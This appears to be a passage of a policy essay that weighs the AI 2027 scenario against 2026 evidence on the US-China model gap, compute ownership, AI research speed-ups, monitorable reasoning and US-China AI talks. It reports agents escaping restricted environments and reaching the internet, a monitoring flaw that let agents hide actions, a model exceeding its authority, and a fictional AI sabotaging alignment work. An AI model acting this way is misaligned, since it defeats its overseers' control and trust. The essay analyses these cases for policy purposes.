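The usual way to measure a lead is to match a follower's model to the older model that performs about as well, then count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Capabilities Index for this, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Similar comparisons appear in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government testing center CAISI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from its British counterpart, AISI. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

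| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

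The smallest figure, four months, measures how far open models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. The open models in Epoch AI's data include American ones from OpenAI and Google and French ones from Mistral, while China's Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. If an American company released its best model openly, the open-model gap would vanish even if China had built nothing new. If China had a strong secret model, the national gap would be smaller than either figure suggests. The two gaps are often similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

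Epoch AI's definition also keeps the figure low. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap grows to six months. Another way to check is to start from the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so at that pace a gap of 8 points takes

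8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to close.

How far GLM-5.2 lags in hacking depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, it matched American models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an AI has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking as of October 2026.

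Some measures show hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reports. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two of the best American models at building websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by the two government centers, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

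Both results can be correct, because a model can be excellent at one kind of work and well behind at another. Results also depend on the kind of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each scored about 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Companies can train for public tests, and a test can't distinguish between good models if they all score near the maximum. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

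Chinese companies may also be staying close partly by learning from American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's work, which means training a model on another model's answers. If he is right, an American company that kept its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4, might pull away faster than the table suggests. The accusation fits the AI Futures Project's argument that slowing American labs would slow China.

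A national lead of about seven months is longer than the two-month lead OpenBrain starts with over DeepCent, but far shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wants. If the United States used six months of it for the safety delay he describes, it would have about a month left. The lead also doesn't belong to a single company. In Epoch AI's data, first place passes to another company after a median of about seven weeks, which supports the AI Futures Project's decision to give the leader in its 2026 scenario only a one-month lead.

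These figures cover only models that testers could examine. American companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true lead may be larger. China could also have unreleased models, though nearly all its leading developers have been publishing theirs.

### Who owns the chips

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses newer Epoch data and puts China's share at around 11%, but it measures share by electrical power, so the two figures don't show that China's share fell. The forecast assumes that China's share will reach about 15% by 2031.

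The totals are close to those in *AI 2027*, where the United States has about 70%. The ratio of three quarters to 15% is five to one, the same as OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent. But OpenBrain is a single company, while the real American total is spread over many owners and uses.

Ownership of AI compute is already quite concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A president who wanted to create a lab like OpenBrain in *AI 2027* would therefore have only a few owners to persuade. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs. The government would have to take much of it from cloud customers and the technology companies' other businesses, which would have more to lose than the rival labs in *AI 2027* and more reason to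 sue.

Without such a merger, the American advantage could disappear in a contest between single projects. If China used all its chips for one project, that project would have around 11% of the world's compute, which could be more than any single American company has. This would be hard for China because its companies need chips to serve their own customers. But in *AI 2027*, China gathers its researchers and chips around DeepCent well before the US government forces a merger, and during that period a five-to-one national advantage in compute might be worth little.

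### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The slowdown ending needs a large lead in research speed as well as in chips. Safer-1 multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 20, Agent-4 by 70 and Safer-3 by 200. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough outside check. The best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since companies began releasing models that reason before they answer. If a multiplier of 20 applied only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, as in the earlier estimate for OpenBrain, the index would rise by

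14 × (20 + 1)/2 = 147 points a year.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain. No speedup like the following has happened, but at 147 points a year the same gain would take 20 days, and with a multiplier of 200 it would take about two. The two-day estimate treats today's pace as the pace without AI help and assumes that each point stays equally hard to gain.

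AI may be contributing to research even if the index rises in a straight line. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI help could be just enough to keep progress steady. More chips could also hide a change in the pace of research, by raising the scores of models whose designers had made few discoveries.

*AI 2027* doesn't predict multipliers of 20 or more for 2026 either. Its Agent-4 reaches a multiplier of 70 in about October 2027. To get there from 2 in September 2026, the multiplier would have to double every two and a half months. If the scenario's schedule ran at 75% of its original pace, as the AI Futures Project's grading suggests, Agent-4 would arrive in August 2028, and doubling every four and a half months would be enough. Anthropic's finding makes the original date look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against the later one.

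A small speed-up also can't show whether progress will eventually become explosive. In the model that Lifland described, this depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder. Research that is 1.5 times faster could be an early stage of an explosion or close to the most that AI will contribute. Repeating the measurement with each new generation of models would be more informative, because it would show whether the speed-up keeps growing.

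At a multiplier below 2, a seven-month lead currently equals less than 14 months of human research. At a multiplier of 100, the same lead would equal 58 years, before diminishing returns. A government planning for a winner's settlement is counting on a jump of that kind, but nobody has yet measured the start of one.

### Whether people can still read the AI's reasoning

OpenBrain's rescue depends on going back to a model whose reasoning people can read. By contrast, OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, became harder to monitor.

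The earlier example of five aligned AIs among 100 shows how much this could cost. An AI that passed the test had a 34% chance of being aligned when the test exposed 90% of the misaligned ones. If the reasoning became so hard to follow that the test exposed only half of them, the chance would be

5 / (5 + 47.5) ≈ 10%.

These numbers are invented, and reasoning that is harder to monitor may still be readable. A developer could also go back to a more readable design. But OpenBrain would lose most of its research speed by doing so, and a company with a seven-week lead would find that choice much harder to make.

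Ordinary testing has caught some problems. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. It is encouraging that the company noticed the problem and gave up a product. But this is a smaller step than the one OpenBrain takes. Agent-4 is dangerous because OpenBrain uses it for research inside the company, and canceling a public release wouldn't stop that.

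Companies have had imperfect control over the models they run internally. After a year in which AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had authorized, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, reach the internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If Agent-4's copies could do the same, locking their shared memory would achieve little. OpenAI also said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring about today's agents, but it is weak evidence that the same systems would contain a much better hacker.

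METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A settlement that relies on the winner's assurance that its AI is under control would face the same problem. The reviewers had to take OpenAI's word for the fixes even though they had access and the company's cooperation, which a rival government would lack.

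By contrast, Anthropic's August 2026 results with automated alignment researchers are evidence that AIs can do useful alignment research. This makes the short schedule in *AI 2027* a little more believable, because AIs do most of the alignment work in that scenario between October 2027 and April 2028. But it is hard to know when to trust them. People can check an AI's research on today's models by testing the resulting method, but nobody could safely run that test on a superintelligence whose failure might be irreversible. In the scenario, Agent-4 also deliberately does some of its alignment research badly.

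Bad behavior in 2026 systems is weak evidence that superintelligence will be misaligned, because the known cases come from systems that failed to hide it or didn't try. Training may remove the tendency or teach later models to conceal it better, and both would look like improvement. The behavior is better evidence about developers, who can find serious faults in models less capable than those in the scenarios, and who keep finding them after the models are in use.

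### Eleven days without training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic announced that it was pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, after blocking internet access and repairing the flaws it had found.

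No law required these pauses, and competitors were free to keep training, so the pauses are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop. But the companies risked little by pausing. Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead, and a company that loses first place for a few weeks can expect to regain it. The committee in *AI 2027* risks more, because it has to take its best researcher out of service while a Chinese rival two months behind keeps going.

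The trigger was also unusually clear. A model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, and engineers could look for the cause and block the route. The evidence against Agent-4 is far more ambiguous, as Harms expects most warning signs to be. The pauses of 2026 show that a developer will stop to fix a security problem it can see, but nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop for months over a problem that might not exist.

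It is also unclear whether China would see a pause as a sign that American companies are willing to be careful or as a chance to catch up, and eleven days is too short to tell.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence". The two governments have therefore not agreed to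 negotiate specifically about AI that is much better than the best humans.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun by November. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Chinese officials who had spent two years comparing tests with the Americans might be quicker to believe a warning like the one about DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027*. However, an AI that guards the test computers could still tamper with the results.

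The incident channel has a more immediate use in a crisis like the one in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise. A quick message from Beijing might help American officials tell a rogue AI's cyberattack from a Chinese one, if they believed it. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. An accidental attack that shuts down a hospital would probably qualify, but a worrying lab result might not, even though it could give much earlier warning of an AI like Agent-4.

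None of this limits anyone's training or lets inspectors into a data center. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. *AI 2040* would draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same gap, since both countries can still lose, but both can also still hope to win, which weakens the case for cooperating.

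The talks show that the two governments can reach an agreement that requires little of either while they compete. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, VOA reports, and Chinese leaders haven't had to say what they would give up to avoid losing. China agreed to a warning channel when it was perhaps seven months behind and had every reason to keep trying to catch up. A government that believed it was about to fall behind permanently would face a different decision, so its willingness to set up a hotline in 2026 is little guide to whether it would sign a settlement.
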